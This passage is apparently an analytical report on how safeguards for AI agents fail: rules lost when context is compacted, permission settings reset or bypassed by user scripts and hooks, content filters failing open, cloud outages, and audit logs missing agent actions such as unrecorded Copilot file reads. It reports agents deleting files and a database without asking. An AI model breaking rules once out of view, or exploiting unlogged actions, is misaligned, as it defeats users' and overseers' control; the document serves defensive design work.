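*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after it disappears from their context. Each of nine tasks gave the agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then some routine work, then a request it could meet only by breaking the rule. Chen ran each task three times on seven models. No agent broke the rule while it was in view. After the conversation was compacted into a summary once, agents broke the rule in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received it. Three other models then checked 81 of the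 compacted runs to see whether the summary had kept the rule. Agents broke the rule in 40% of the runs where the summary had dropped it and in none of the runs where it had survived.

Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. On the five tasks with rules specific to an organisation, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction also affected these rules most in the main test, raising violations by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not exposing secret keys. Models often follow a general norm even when nobody has stated it, but they can't guess that a particular company forbids purchases over $100.

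Chen's experiment deliberately used very short summaries, so its figure of 30% is not an estimate for everyday use. In a separate test, the rule survived in 88% of summaries of up to 300 words, but in only 23% of those of up to 15 words. Comparing runs that kept the rule with runs that lost it is more informative, because the result depends less on summary length.

Where the rule was stored also made a large difference. When Chen put it in the system message, a block of instructions that many agent programs preserve through every compaction, violations did not rise. They rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 when it was an entry loaded from the agent's memory. The last result is relevant to Yue's case because, after her emails disappeared, the agent recorded her rule in a file called MEMORY.md. Compaction does not erase that file, but if the software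 loads it only once, the rule becomes part of the conversation and a later summary can drop it.

### Settings that changed

A permission setting is stored outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove it, but software can lose or change it in other ways. The evidence for this is much weaker than the experiments above, because it consists of individual posts on companies' support forums that nobody has independently verified.

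*Unified Permissions fail to save* is a user's post about version 1.22.2 of Antigravity, Google's coding program. The user reported that a new settings screen accepted permission rules but never saved them to disk. After a restart, the screen was blank and the agent was in "always proceed" mode. Closing the program also caused a crash that corrupted its database, and the conversation history was gone at the next launch. The thread has two follow-up requests for attention, including one reporting that the latest update had not fixed the problem, but no reply from Google.

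When Claude Code deliberately drops a session's approvals, the agent has to ask again. Antigravity's reported failure had the opposite effect because the program fell back to a permissive mode when it had no rules.

Two reports concern Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. *Latest update reset settings around deletion, Cursor deleted files* (August 2025) comes from a user who had set the agent to "Ask Every Time". After an update, the setting read "Use Allowlist", which lets the agent run listed commands without asking. The list was empty, yet the agent deleted a file without asking, and the user had to recover it with git, which keeps earlier versions of files. The user presumed that the update had changed the setting. Cursor replied only that the user could change it back.

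The user also expected an empty list to permit nothing, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying by default requires. If the report is right, Cursor either did not apply the list to file deletions or treated an empty list as no restriction. Restoring the list after an update would not have fixed either problem.

The other Cursor report, *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, dates from July 2026. The user always chose Allowlist mode, but the editor kept switching to Auto-review and running commands without asking. One of those commands deleted a database. The user changed the mode back at least ten times.

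Cursor replied that the setting was saving correctly. Its approval prompt included a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", ticked by default, and anyone who clicked Run without unticking it switched modes. In a second reply, Cursor defended the design, saying that automatic review is safer for people who approve every command without thinking. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands partly supports that argument. But this user had chosen to approve commands personally and reported watching them closely. In the last post in the thread, someone complains that no such box appears, so Cursor's explanation may not cover every case.

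If the explanation is correct, the program recorded a change that the user had technically approved while trying to approve a single command, and it lost nothing. Anthropic's testers noticed few dangerous commands, so a ticked box on a routine prompt is a poor way to ask for a lasting change in permissions.

### Users who force approval

Other users complain that permissive settings become strict. SynapseAI's *bypassPermissions mode resets to 'default' during long sessions at system boundaries* is an entry in a database of fixes for agent errors. It links to an issue on Claude Code's public tracker. A user had set the mode that bypasses permission prompts, but long sessions went back to asking before file edits. The suggested fix is a hook that approves each edit automatically.

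A second entry, *Ralph Loop*, describes a plug-in that runs the agent repeatedly. Each pass switched the agent out of bypass mode, so it couldn't work unattended overnight. The workaround is a script that changes the editor's saved state to turn bypass mode back on before the session restarts. Both entries are second-hand summaries, and neither establishes why the mode changed.

Cursor has confirmed one bug of this kind. In *Cursor cli*, a user resumed a session from the command line, and the agent refused to edit files because the saved session was in the restrictive "ask" mode. Cursor acknowledged that no command-line option could switch the session out of that mode.

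The worst immediate result of unwanted strictness is an unnecessary prompt, but users' workarounds can outlast the bug. The hook in the first case belongs in the user's general settings file, so it applies to every project. If that user later selects Manual mode to work on something sensitive, the hook can approve edits that would otherwise trigger a prompt in Claude Code. The user then has less protection than the original bypass mode gave, because bypass mode at least appears on the status bar.

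### Keeping a restriction in force

No single remedy covers all these failures.

| Failure | Store the rule outside the conversation | Repeat the rule after compaction | Check settings at start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary omits "ask first" | Works if a rule can name the action | Reduces violations | No effect |
| Permission rules never reach the disk | No help, because the stored rules are missing | No effect | Works if a separate record shows that rules existed |
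| An update changes the mode | No help if the update can overwrite the setting | No effect | Works if the program kept the earlier choice |
| A ticked box changes the mode | No help, because the program saves the new mode | No effect | No help, because the new setting looks valid |

Storing a rule outside the conversation gives the strongest protection against compaction, because the permission system applies it whether or not the agent remembers it. Rules that match commands still miss some commands. Anthropic warns that in Claude Code's Code Mode, where the agent writes a program to carry out several actions, the agent can run shell commands in forms the rules do not match.

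For instructions that need judgement, the software can save the user's words and reinsert them after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. This cut violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time. In a test on three models, it did not make the agents excessively cautious, and they completed 99% of requests that the rules allowed.

Someone or something has to identify the instructions first. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and copy any lasting instruction to a separate list, which the software attached to each summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the instructions. In a test with two possible answers to each question, a model's rate of following the instructions rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to between 93 and 96%. However, an instruction missing from the list is still unprotected, and the software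 may keep repeating an instruction after the user withdraws it.

A program should check its settings when it starts. Because an empty list of rules is a valid setting, the program needs a second record, such as the number of rules and the date of the last change, to tell a user who never wrote any rules from one whose rules were lost. This record should be kept where the agent can't edit it and the same crash is unlikely to destroy it. If the settings don't match this record, the program can start in its strictest mode and show the user what is missing. When an update renames or removes a mode, the program can move the user to an equally strict one or ask them to choose again.

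Claude Code falls back to stricter settings in some cases. If the settings select auto mode but it is unavailable, the session starts in Manual mode. A project's own settings files cannot switch on bypass mode, so a downloaded project cannot use them to remove the user's approval prompts. When no setting exists, the default depends on how the session starts. An unattended run from a script starts in Manual mode and denies any action that needs approval but doesn't have it. A terminal session usually starts in auto mode, so a terminal user whose saved preference for Manual mode disappeared would usually move to automatic review. Only the status bar and perhaps a one-time notice would show the change.

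Starting in the strictest mode disrupts unattended work, because every action that needs approval fails until someone returns. If a program did this after every restart, users would have the same reason they have now to write scripts that force approval. A check triggered only by evidence of missing settings would interrupt them less often. Changes that loosen permissions should also require a separate, deliberate choice, which would address the ticked box in Cursor without adding prompts to routine work.

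## Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare: checks that stand in the path of every request

Claude Code denies an action when its classifier gives no verdict, which usually delays only one programmer waiting for one task. Denying requests does much more harm when a company checks them for thousands of businesses, because shops can't take orders and staff can't log in while the check is down. Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare each now let some requests through when a check can't run, or have promised to.

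### Azure's content filter

Azure OpenAI is a Microsoft service that companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. A content filter checks both the prompt (the text sent to the model) and the completion (the text the model produces). Its classification models look for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content and grade its severity. Optional classifiers look for other problems, such as attempts to make the model break its rules.

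When the filter is working, a block is easy to notice. A prompt that exceeds the customer's severity threshold produces an HTTP 400 error. If the filter blocks a completion, the response usually contains no text, and its finish_reason field is set to "content_filter".

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes if Azure's filter is down or cannot finish in time, so the filter fails open in both cases. The response arrives with code 200 (success), and in Microsoft's example finish_reason also has an ordinary value. The only sign of the failure is an error object in the content_filter_results field, with the message "The contents are not filtered".

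This is easier to defend for text than for actions. Most prompts are harmless, so most unfiltered replies are too, and Microsoft separately monitors the service for signs of misuse. An application can also discard an unfiltered reply before anyone reads it, but it can't take back an email that an agent has sent. Microsoft now also offers classifiers, both in preview, for an agent's tool calls (its requests to use other software) and for the tools' responses. Customers who rely on these classifiers should find out whether a tool call runs when they are unavailable.

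### What a customer must do to notice

A customer who wants unfiltered completions blocked has to write that rule into their own application. It needs to do four things:

1. Hold each completion back from the user, and from any program that would act on it.
2. Look for an error object in the filter results, even though the response reports success.
3. If there is an error, try again, send the text to a second filter or refuse to show it.
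4. Record the event so that staff can find the unfiltered responses later.

Microsoft lists the second step among its best practices, but a programmer can easily get it wrong. *Content filtering*, an older version of Microsoft's documentation, names the field content_filter_result, without the final "s". A program that looks for one name may find nothing if the service uses the other. It could then treat the missing field as a clean result, since Microsoft's basic examples of successful responses contain no moderation details.

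The program can avoid this mistake by requiring evidence that the filter ran. With annotations enabled, Azure returns a severity grade for each category of content, even when the grade is "safe". The program can refuse to show any completion without these grades. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying by default, and it works even if Microsoft renames the error field.

Streaming makes the first step harder because Azure sends the completion in pieces, and many applications display each piece as it arrives. If the application is notified only at the end that the filter did not run, the user has already read the text.

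The filter can also work on one route but be missing from another. Someone replying to a customer on a Microsoft Learn question page said the filter behaved correctly in direct tests but might not apply to requests made through an agent, and suggested sending the text separately to Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's filtering service. One forum reply is weak evidence of a general fault, but customers can test their own systems by sending each route a prompt that should be blocked.

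### A guardrail that blocks by default

A separate filter lets the customer decide what happens when it fails. Prisma AIRS, a product from the security company Palo Alto Networks, scans the inputs and outputs of AI applications. cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, on a developer's GitHub site, describes a plug-in that connects it to an agent. The plug-in has a setting called fail_closed, which is on by default. If a scan fails because of an error, a timeout or a network problem, the plug-in responds at several points:

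- It keeps the user's message out of the conversation history.
- It replaces the agent's reply with an apology and an invitation to try again.
- It blocks the agent's tool call and gives the failed scan as the reason.

With the setting off, the message, the reply and the tool call all go through.

The plug-in also saves a result when a scan fails. That result makes later checks block sensitive tools and any tool that writes or edits files, as they would if the scan had found a threat. Its fields for threats, such as malicious code, are all false and its category is "scan-failure", so anyone who reads it can tell that the scan failed.

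Some of the plug-in's checks have a probabilistic mode, in which the model decides whether to request a scan. The plug-in rejects any configuration that combines this mode with fail_closed. According to the guide, if the model skips a scan during an outage, no scan fails, so the rule for failed scans never takes effect. The same problem would affect any monitor that runs only when an agent chooses to call it, so software outside the agent has to start the check for a fail-closed rule to work.

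This safeguard covers only one misleading combination. The plug-in's error message suggests turning fail_closed off, making the scans compulsory or disabling them. A user can therefore keep fail_closed on while disabling a check, which leaves the setting with no effect on that check. The setting also does not apply to the plug-in's logging functions, which send records without waiting for a reply, so an action can go ahead even if its record is lost.

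### Google Cloud: a policy with blank fields

On 12 June 2025, a fault in one checking program disrupted Google Cloud, Google Workspace and many businesses that depend on them. The program, Service Control, helps decide whether to accept requests to Google's APIs (the interfaces other software uses to reach its services) by checking that each request is authorised, complies with policy and stays within its usage quota. Each region runs its own copies, which read policies from a regional database. Ventrata, a Google customer, reproduces Google's incident report in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), and Willison (2025) quotes the same account of the cause.

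The failure developed in stages:

1. On 29 May, Google added code for extra quota checks and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release.
2. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy with unintended blank fields entered the databases. They copied it around the world within seconds.
3. Service Control tried to use a value that was not there and crashed. Each time it restarted it read the same policy and crashed again, in every region.
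4. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The new code had an off switch, which Google calls a "red button". It was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40.

Google had released the program gradually, but the data it read arrived everywhere at once. The new code also lacked a feature flag, a setting that would have let Google turn the code on for its internal projects first. Google says in ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* that a flag would have exposed the problem before it reached customers.

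Restarting often fixes a crashed program because it clears whatever was wrong in memory. Here the fault was in the stored data, so every restart loaded it again. A monitor that reads a damaged approval or budget at start-up could likewise fail again after every automatic restart.

According to BTW Media, customers' existing servers largely kept running, but customers had trouble inspecting, changing or repairing them. GitLab's *Incident Review* records that its staff struggled to reach Google's control console, could not load the support page and contacted Google through a shared Slack channel. The outage also took down Google's status page, so Google did not post its first notice until about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. An alarm that reports a failed monitor should not run on the same servers as the monitor.

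### Restart surges

Once the red button was in place, the smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region, full recovery took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The copies of Service Control there restarted together and overloaded the database they all read from. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start at a time and send some of the traffic to other databases. Some Google products took longer, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) shows the whole incident as open for 7 hours and 27 minutes.

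Google admitted that Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff, the usual protection against such surges. With exponential backoff, a program that fails to connect waits before trying again and doubles the wait after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8. Randomising the waits stops programs that failed at the same time from all retrying at once.

Suppose 10,000 copies of a program must each read a database once before starting, and the database can answer 500 reads a second. If they all try in the same second, demand is 20 times capacity. The database may spend its time on requests whose senders have already given up, so even the first 500 may not succeed. If each copy instead picks a random moment in the next minute, the database gets about 167 requests a second and can answer them all.

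AI monitors have the same problem. While a fail-closed monitor is down, agents accumulate blocked actions, and many will retry them as soon as it returns, when it may still be reloading approvals and budgets. If the extra load makes its checks time out, the system denies more actions, which causes more retries. A fail-open system has no such backlog, but overload is worse for it in one respect, because actions go through unchecked during the surge, after the operator thinks the outage is over. Claude Code's limit of ten responses without a verdict helps because it caps how often each session can retry before a person sends another message.

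### Why Google chose to fail open

Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so it can still serve requests when one check fails. It also promised to roll out data changes gradually and to put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag.

Failing open is reasonable for the quota check that broke. If it is missing for an hour, some customers may exceed their limits, and Google can correct much of that afterwards. Failing open is far more dangerous for authorisation, because a stranger could read or delete a customer's data. Google does not distinguish between the two in its promise, but separating the parts allows it to let requests past a broken quota check while still refusing anyone who lacks authorisation.

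An agent's permission system could make the same division. During a fault, it might let the agent exceed a limit on how many files it can read while still blocking it from the production database. Even when a limit fails open, the system should keep counting usage so that the total is right when enforcement resumes.

### Cloudflare: one fault with two outcomes

Cloudflare runs a network between websites and their visitors that speeds up traffic and blocks attacks. It estimates that about 20% of websites use its services, according to Krebs on Security (2025). One of its checks is a machine-learning model that gives each request a bot score, an estimate of whether the request came from a person or an automated program. Website owners can write rules that block requests based on this score.

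The model needs a file that lists its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network, because operators of malicious bots change their methods quickly. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database that supplies this file. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, explained in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (2025) that the query that generates the file then began to return duplicate entries. The proxy, the software that handles visitors' requests, had reserved memory for at most 200 features, far more than the 60 or so it normally used. With the duplicates, the new file exceeded that limit.

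Cloudflare was moving customers from one version of its proxy to another at the time, and the two versions handled the oversized file differently.

| Proxy version | What the software did | Customer's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | Crashed on an error it did not handle | Any, if the traffic depended on the bot check | Visitors saw an error page |
| Old | Kept running and gave every request a score of zero | Block likely bots | Many real visitors were treated as bots |
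| Old | Kept running and gave every request a score of zero | Do not use the bot score | Visitors noticed nothing |

The new version failed closed, but Cloudflare (2025) later called this kind of hard failure "incorrectly applied", so the company had not deliberately chosen to put security first. The old version is harder to classify because it replaced the missing score with zero, and each customer's rules then determined whether visitors got through. If zero had meant a definite human, the same fault would have let every bot in.

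An invented score looks like a real one, just as a spending counter reset to zero looks like a real total. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2025) records a smaller incident on 3 December, in which a wrong bot score of 1 may have blocked legitimate traffic. A separate value for "no score", like the "scan-failure" category in the Prisma AIRS plug-in, would let customers decide in advance how to treat unscored visitors.

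The outage was also hard to diagnose. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute cycle could produce either a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time, and some engineers suspected an attack. The first errors appeared at 11:28 UTC. Cloudflare stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had put an earlier file in place by 14:30, when most traffic returned to normal. It restored the last affected services at 17:06.

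A monitor that returns to normal after one successful check would have switched on and off with these files. It would be safer to require successful checks over a period longer than the fault's cycle, or to keep a restriction in place until someone finds the cause.

### Locked out of the controls

During the outage, many customers couldn't reach the settings that might have helped them. The login page of Cloudflare's dashboard uses Turnstile, its tool for telling people from bots, which depended on the failed proxy. Customers who weren't already logged in therefore couldn't log in from 11:30 to 13:10. A second period of login trouble, from 14:40 to 15:30, began after Cloudflare had restored the file, when a backlog of login attempts overloaded the dashboard. Recovery caused this surge, as it did when Service Control restarted.

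Cloudflare Access, which controls who can log in to companies' internal applications, also failed for most users. It failed closed, so nobody whose login failed reached the application behind it. People with existing sessions could keep working, because a session is a remembered approval. Such approvals can become stale, so a company that had dismissed someone that morning would have needed a way to end their access that did not depend on a fresh login check.

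In *Code Orange* (2025), the plan it published after the outage, Cloudflare admits that its security systems also kept its own employees from the tools they needed to fix the fault. A permission system that fails closed can lock out the people who have to repair it, so they need another way in that does not rely on it. That second route also needs strong protection, because an attacker could use it to bypass the permission system.

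Some website owners escaped the outage by routing their traffic around Cloudflare. Others could not, because the dashboard was unreachable or because Cloudflare also ran their domain names. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several high-profile sites appeared to have bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. That is longer than the roughly five and a half hours between the first errors and the last repair.

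These owners had in effect chosen to fail open, and they lost Cloudflare's protection against bots and common web application attacks. Turner pointed out that criminals watching a site could see from its public DNS records that it had left Cloudflare and attack while it was exposed. He advised owners to check whether any intruders remained in their systems after the protection returned. Krebs on Security reports no confirmed break-in resulting from a bypass, so the size of this danger is uncertain.

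### What Cloudflare changed

Before Cloudflare had finished its repairs, a second outage on 5 December affected about 28% of its web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers were strengthening protection against a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. An internal testing tool could not handle one of the changes, so they turned off the tool's rules with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. Nobody had used the switch on that type of rule before, and doing so exposed a years-old bug that made the older proxy return errors.

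The kill switch had helped in earlier incidents, so the case doesn't show that Cloudflare was wrong to have one. In *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), a reliability engineer who strongly supports such switches notes that every reliability feature adds complexity and can cause failures of its own. The same applies to a monitor's recovery mode. The code that restricts the agent may not work if nobody has run it before the first real outage.

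By May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had completed the work needed to prevent a repeat of both outages. Three of its changes are relevant to permission systems:

- Most internal configuration changes now reach the network gradually. A system called Snapstone watches for problems as they spread and can reverse them automatically.
- If software cannot read a new configuration, it keeps using the old one where possible, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no usable old version exists, the software fails open or closed according to a decision made for that particular case.
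- Staff have backup ways to gain access to 18 important services. More than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

For the bot model, Cloudflare has chosen to fail open if the old file is missing too, so visitors would reach websites without a reliable score. Cloudflare had said in December that it would probably let customers choose between failing open and failing closed for some services. This makes sense because the harm from a mistake varies. A newspaper may prefer to let bots read its articles for an hour rather than close its site, while a ticket seller may prefer a short closure to letting bots buy every seat.

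These accounts of the repairs come from Cloudflare itself. The design addresses the causes of both outages, but only another bad configuration would show how well it works in practice.

### When failing open is worth the risk

The argument for failing open is that most requests are legitimate, so closing a service for an hour refuses every legitimate request to stop a small number of harmful ones. Cloudflare considers serving traffic without a bot score "a much better outcome than downtime". This is probably right for bot scores, since a website's other defences stay in place when a score is missing.

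The argument weakens if attackers notice the outage, because the share of harmful requests may then be higher than on a normal day. A filter that lets requests through when it times out, as Azure's does, also gives attackers a reason to try to slow it down.

Google and Cloudflare also had an incentive to avoid more downtime, because they sell availability and had just apologised to customers for losing it. Customers complain about downtime immediately, but a break-in during an hour without checks may go unnoticed for months, which is why Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusing access by default. The decisions of large cloud providers are therefore useful evidence about the harm from downtime, but weaker evidence about the harm from letting bad requests through.

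Cloudflare's email service shows how to limit that harm. During the November outage, it lost access to a source of information about suspicious senders but kept delivering email, with less accurate spam detection. It also failed to move some messages automatically, and Cloudflare later reviewed and corrected all the affected messages. It could do this because the messages still existed and someone could tell which ones were affected.

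An agent's actions vary in the same ways. A monitor can fail open at little risk when the agent drafts replies for a person to send, because the drafts can wait for review. If the agent sends payments to new recipients, a later review may not catch a mistake until the money is gone. A company can set a different rule for each kind of action, and a later section gives the point at which stopping the agent would do as much harm as letting it continue.

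### The last configuration that worked

A system can avoid some of these choices by keeping its last known good configuration, because the check continues to run. The system tests each new configuration before using it, for example by looking for blank fields or too many entries. If the test fails, it keeps the old version, alerts its operators and saves the rejected file for them to examine. It also has to store the old version on disk, or a restart during the fault would leave it with no configuration to use.

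Rejecting the bad data and carrying on with data from a few minutes earlier would probably have prevented both main outages. Google's databases received a policy with blank fields, and Cloudflare's proxy received a file over a fixed limit. A program could have detected either problem. This method is less useful against a bad configuration that looks valid, such as a rule that allows payments of up to $10,000 when someone meant $1,000.

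Calling a version "known good" means only that the system has worked with it so far. Google's faulty code caused no trouble for two weeks because nothing had triggered the fault. If the fault is in the code, restoring older data may only hide it until similar data triggers it again.

The main danger of this method is staleness, and how serious it is depends on what the old version contains.

| What the system keeps using | What can go wrong |
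|---|---|
| Features for a bot-detection model | It may miss the newest bots |
| A list of permissions | It may allow something a person has since forbidden |
| A spending counter | It misses recent spending and allows too much |

An hour-old list of permissions could be dangerous, even though an hour-old bot model is probably nearly as good as a new one. Suppose a manager withdraws an agent's access to payroll records at 14:00, and the new permissions file contains a formatting error. The system rejects the file and keeps the 13:55 version, so the agent still has access.

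Restoring an old copy is the wrong remedy for counters. In the earlier example, an agent with a $1,000 daily limit had spent $900. If the last saved counter shows $700, restoring it lets the agent spend another $300, so the day's total can reach $1,200. The system still needs to compare the counter with the payment ledger.

Permission systems can reduce the danger by giving each saved version an expiry time. A bot-detection model might remain usable for a day, while a list of payment permissions might expire after ten minutes and limit the agent to read-only work. The system can also keep a separate, simpler list of cancelled approvals and apply it on top of whichever permissions file is in use, so that an error in the main file would not restore them.

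Gradual releases cause a smaller version of the same problem. If a new permissions file takes an hour to reach every server, a withdrawn approval still works on some of them for most of that hour. Cloudflare's experience is a good reason to release new permissions slowly, but a withdrawal usually needs to take effect everywhere at once. An error in an emergency withdrawal can still cause an outage, so the program that reads the separate list should skip any entry it cannot parse, alert an operator and apply the rest.

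## Audit logs with missing periods: detecting a gap and deciding what it means

An audit log records who did what in a computer system. After its November outage, Cloudflare could correct misplaced emails because the messages still existed. But someone who wants to know what an agent did during an outage may have only the log, and the log may have gaps too. Two failures at Microsoft, one in 2024 and one in 2025, left customers with incomplete logs for very different reasons.

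### Two weeks of incomplete security logs

At about 23:00 UTC on 2 September 2024, some of the programs that upload log data to Microsoft's internal logging platform began to malfunction. In a review quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, Microsoft attributed the malfunction to a bug that surfaced when engineers released a fix for a different bug. Microsoft says it detected the problem on 5 September. Its engineers took another two weeks to introduce a workaround that periodically restarted the programs or their servers, and this was only partly effective. A Microsoft vice president told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had since dealt with the problem by rolling back a service change.

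Customers' services kept running, so users saw no sign of a problem. The affected data included sign-in records from Entra (Microsoft's login system) and alerts in Sentinel (which customers use to look for attacks). Some of the lost data cannot be recovered.

Microsoft told customers in a notice, first reported by Business Insider, that the gap ran from 2 to 19 September. According to cloudscout.one's *Multiple Services* (2024), a message about the incident appeared on Microsoft's administration site on 3 October, four weeks after detection. Only a global administrator or a designated privacy reader could open it, so a security analyst with neither role depended on a colleague to pass it on.

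The logs were also only partly missing, so a customer who checked that sign-in records were still arriving could have seen plenty and concluded that logging worked.

### File reads that Copilot did not record

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a company's files to answer employees' questions, and the audit log should show which files it opened. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio was testing a new feature that relied on these entries and noticed that some were missing. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* explains that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the log showing that the file had been opened. An employee could also cause this deliberately by wording a request in a certain way.

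Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the flaw about a year before Korman found it. Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and said in a call on 14 August that it had no plans to tell customers. It also declined to give the flaw a number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, because the fix would reach customers automatically. Pistachio sells security products and gives only its own side of this exchange.

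Microsoft's reasoning makes sense for the flaw, since customers did not have to install anything. It makes less sense for the log, because fixing the software does not restore entries missing from earlier months. Copilot's file reads normally appear as Copilot interactions, not as ordinary file accesses, so no second entry made up for a missing one. A company that used Copilot before the fix cannot tell from this log which reads are missing or how many.

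Pistachio describes the log as empty in these cases, while Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes audit events with some of their contents missing. The difference matters for detection because counting entries reveals a missing entry but not an entry that lacks a file name. Microsoft's sign-in logs had incomplete entries for about 40 days in the summer of 2024. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024), the final error results of some multi-factor logins did not appear.

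### How to find a missing record

In September 2024, Microsoft's software lost records after creating them, whereas Copilot did not create a complete record. Sequence numbers, heartbeats and hash chains can help with lost records, but they cannot reveal an action that the software never recorded.

A company can find unrecorded actions by comparing its audit log with a second record from a different program, such as a file server's own list of reads. It can also perform a known action at regular intervals and check that the right entry appears in the log. Korman found the Copilot fault in roughly this way, although he was not looking for it.

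Sequence numbers are the simplest way to find lost records. If a log contains records 41, 42 and 44, record 43 is missing. The program that creates each record has to assign its number, because if the central log server numbers records as they arrive, a record lost on the way leaves no gap. The program also has to either keep its counter through a crash or use a new identifier each time it starts, so that nobody confuses record 5 from before the crash with record 5 from after it.

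A missing number can be detected only when a later record arrives. If the records stop, the log looks the same as if the agent had nothing to do. A heartbeat is a message that a program sends at regular intervals or at set points in its work to show that it is still running. Another machine raises an alarm if an expected heartbeat does not arrive.

A heartbeat is more useful at the end of a task than at the start. Suppose a scheduler starts an agent every hour, but the model provider rejects every request. A heartbeat sent at the start of each task would arrive on time all day even though the agent completes nothing, while one sent at the end would be missing within the first hour. The end-of-task heartbeat can also include the task's outcome and the number of records the agent produced, so that the receiving machine can check whether all the records arrived.

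Monitors need this protection for their incoming data as well as their own operation. WatchGuard's *Managed Services Update on M365 Monitoring Interruption* (2026) describes a task that fed Microsoft 365 data to the company's threat-detection service. The task stopped running correctly on a Saturday in January 2026, and the company fixed it 56.5 hours later. Microsoft's built-in alerts still worked, but WatchGuard's service lost some of its detections. A detector that receives no data raises no alerts, so a gap in its data can easily look like a period without threats.

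### A hash chain with five records

A hash chain links each record to the one before it, so that removing or changing a record breaks the link. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and in practice nobody can find two different texts that share one. Each record's hash is

h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)

where H is the hash function, h_(i-1) is the previous record's hash, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The log stores each record together with its hash. Suppose an agent produces five records:

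1. The agent opens a customer folder.
2. The agent reads a price list.
3. The agent emails the price list to an outside address.
4. The agent edits a report.
5. The agent finishes its task.

If record 3 and its hash disappear, a program that checks the log goes straight from record 2 to record 4. It calculates H(h_2, record 4), but the stored h_4 came from H(h_3, record 4), so the two do not match. The mismatch shows that something is missing after record 2, but not what it was.

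If records 4 and 5 disappear instead, the checker calculates h_1, h_2 and h_3, and all three match. The log is identical to the complete log that existed just after the agent sent the email. To detect the loss, the checker needs the latest record count and hash from another source. If another machine has stored "5 records, ending in h_5", the checker can tell that a log of three records is too short. An end-of-task heartbeat can carry both values.

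The outside copy also protects against deliberate tampering. The hash function is public, so an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can remove a record and recalculate every later hash.

| What happens to the log | Chain alone | Chain with the count and last hash kept elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Record 3 disappears | Detected | Detected |
| Records 4 and 5 disappear | Missed | Detected, because the count is 3 instead of 5 |
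| An attacker removes record 3 and recalculates the later hashes | Missed | Detected, because the count is 4 |
| An attacker replaces record 3 with an invented one and recalculates | Missed | Detected, because the last hash is different |
| The agent acts without creating a record | Missed | Missed |

These results depend on keeping the outside copy where the agent cannot change it. The copy must also be recent. If the system sends it once a minute, a crash can still destroy up to a minute of records without anyone being able to tell.

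A crash can also happen after an agent acts but before the system records the action. To detect this, the system can write one record before the action and another after it. If only the first exists, the agent may or may not have completed the action, and someone has to check. Adding a payment to a spending counter before sending it is the same precaution.

### What US security controls require when logging fails

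NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls for US government systems, and many companies also use it. Its control for logging failures, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an organisation to alert the people it has named within a time it has set, and to take any further actions it has specified, such as shutting the system down or overwriting the oldest records. NIST's guidance allows an organisation to decide that the alert is enough.

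Five enhancements can make the control stricter. AU-5(4) requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a mode with limited functions when specified logging failures occur, unless "an alternate audit logging capability exists". For example, if the central log server fails, an agent can keep working if it can still log its actions to a protected local file. The exception is harder to justify if both logs use the same disk or the same faulty software.

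NIST publishes starting sets of controls, called baselines, for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. All three baselines include AU-5, but none includes its shutdown enhancement. According to myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, NIST accepts that an organisation may judge a logging failure too minor to justify stopping its core work.

NIST is also preparing overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular technologies. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), updated on 20 October, lists single agents and groups of agents among the proposed uses but does not list a finished overlay for agents. (A September executive order told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

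NIST's January outline of a different overlay, for AI systems that make predictions, gives some idea of its approach. The outline proposes controls for event logging, log review and fail-safe procedures (NIST, 2026). AU-5 is not on the list, which NIST describes as incomplete. The outline is for organisations that already use the moderate baseline, so the basic alert would still apply but the shutdown would not. NIST plans to finish the series, including the volume on agents, in 2027 if it has the resources.

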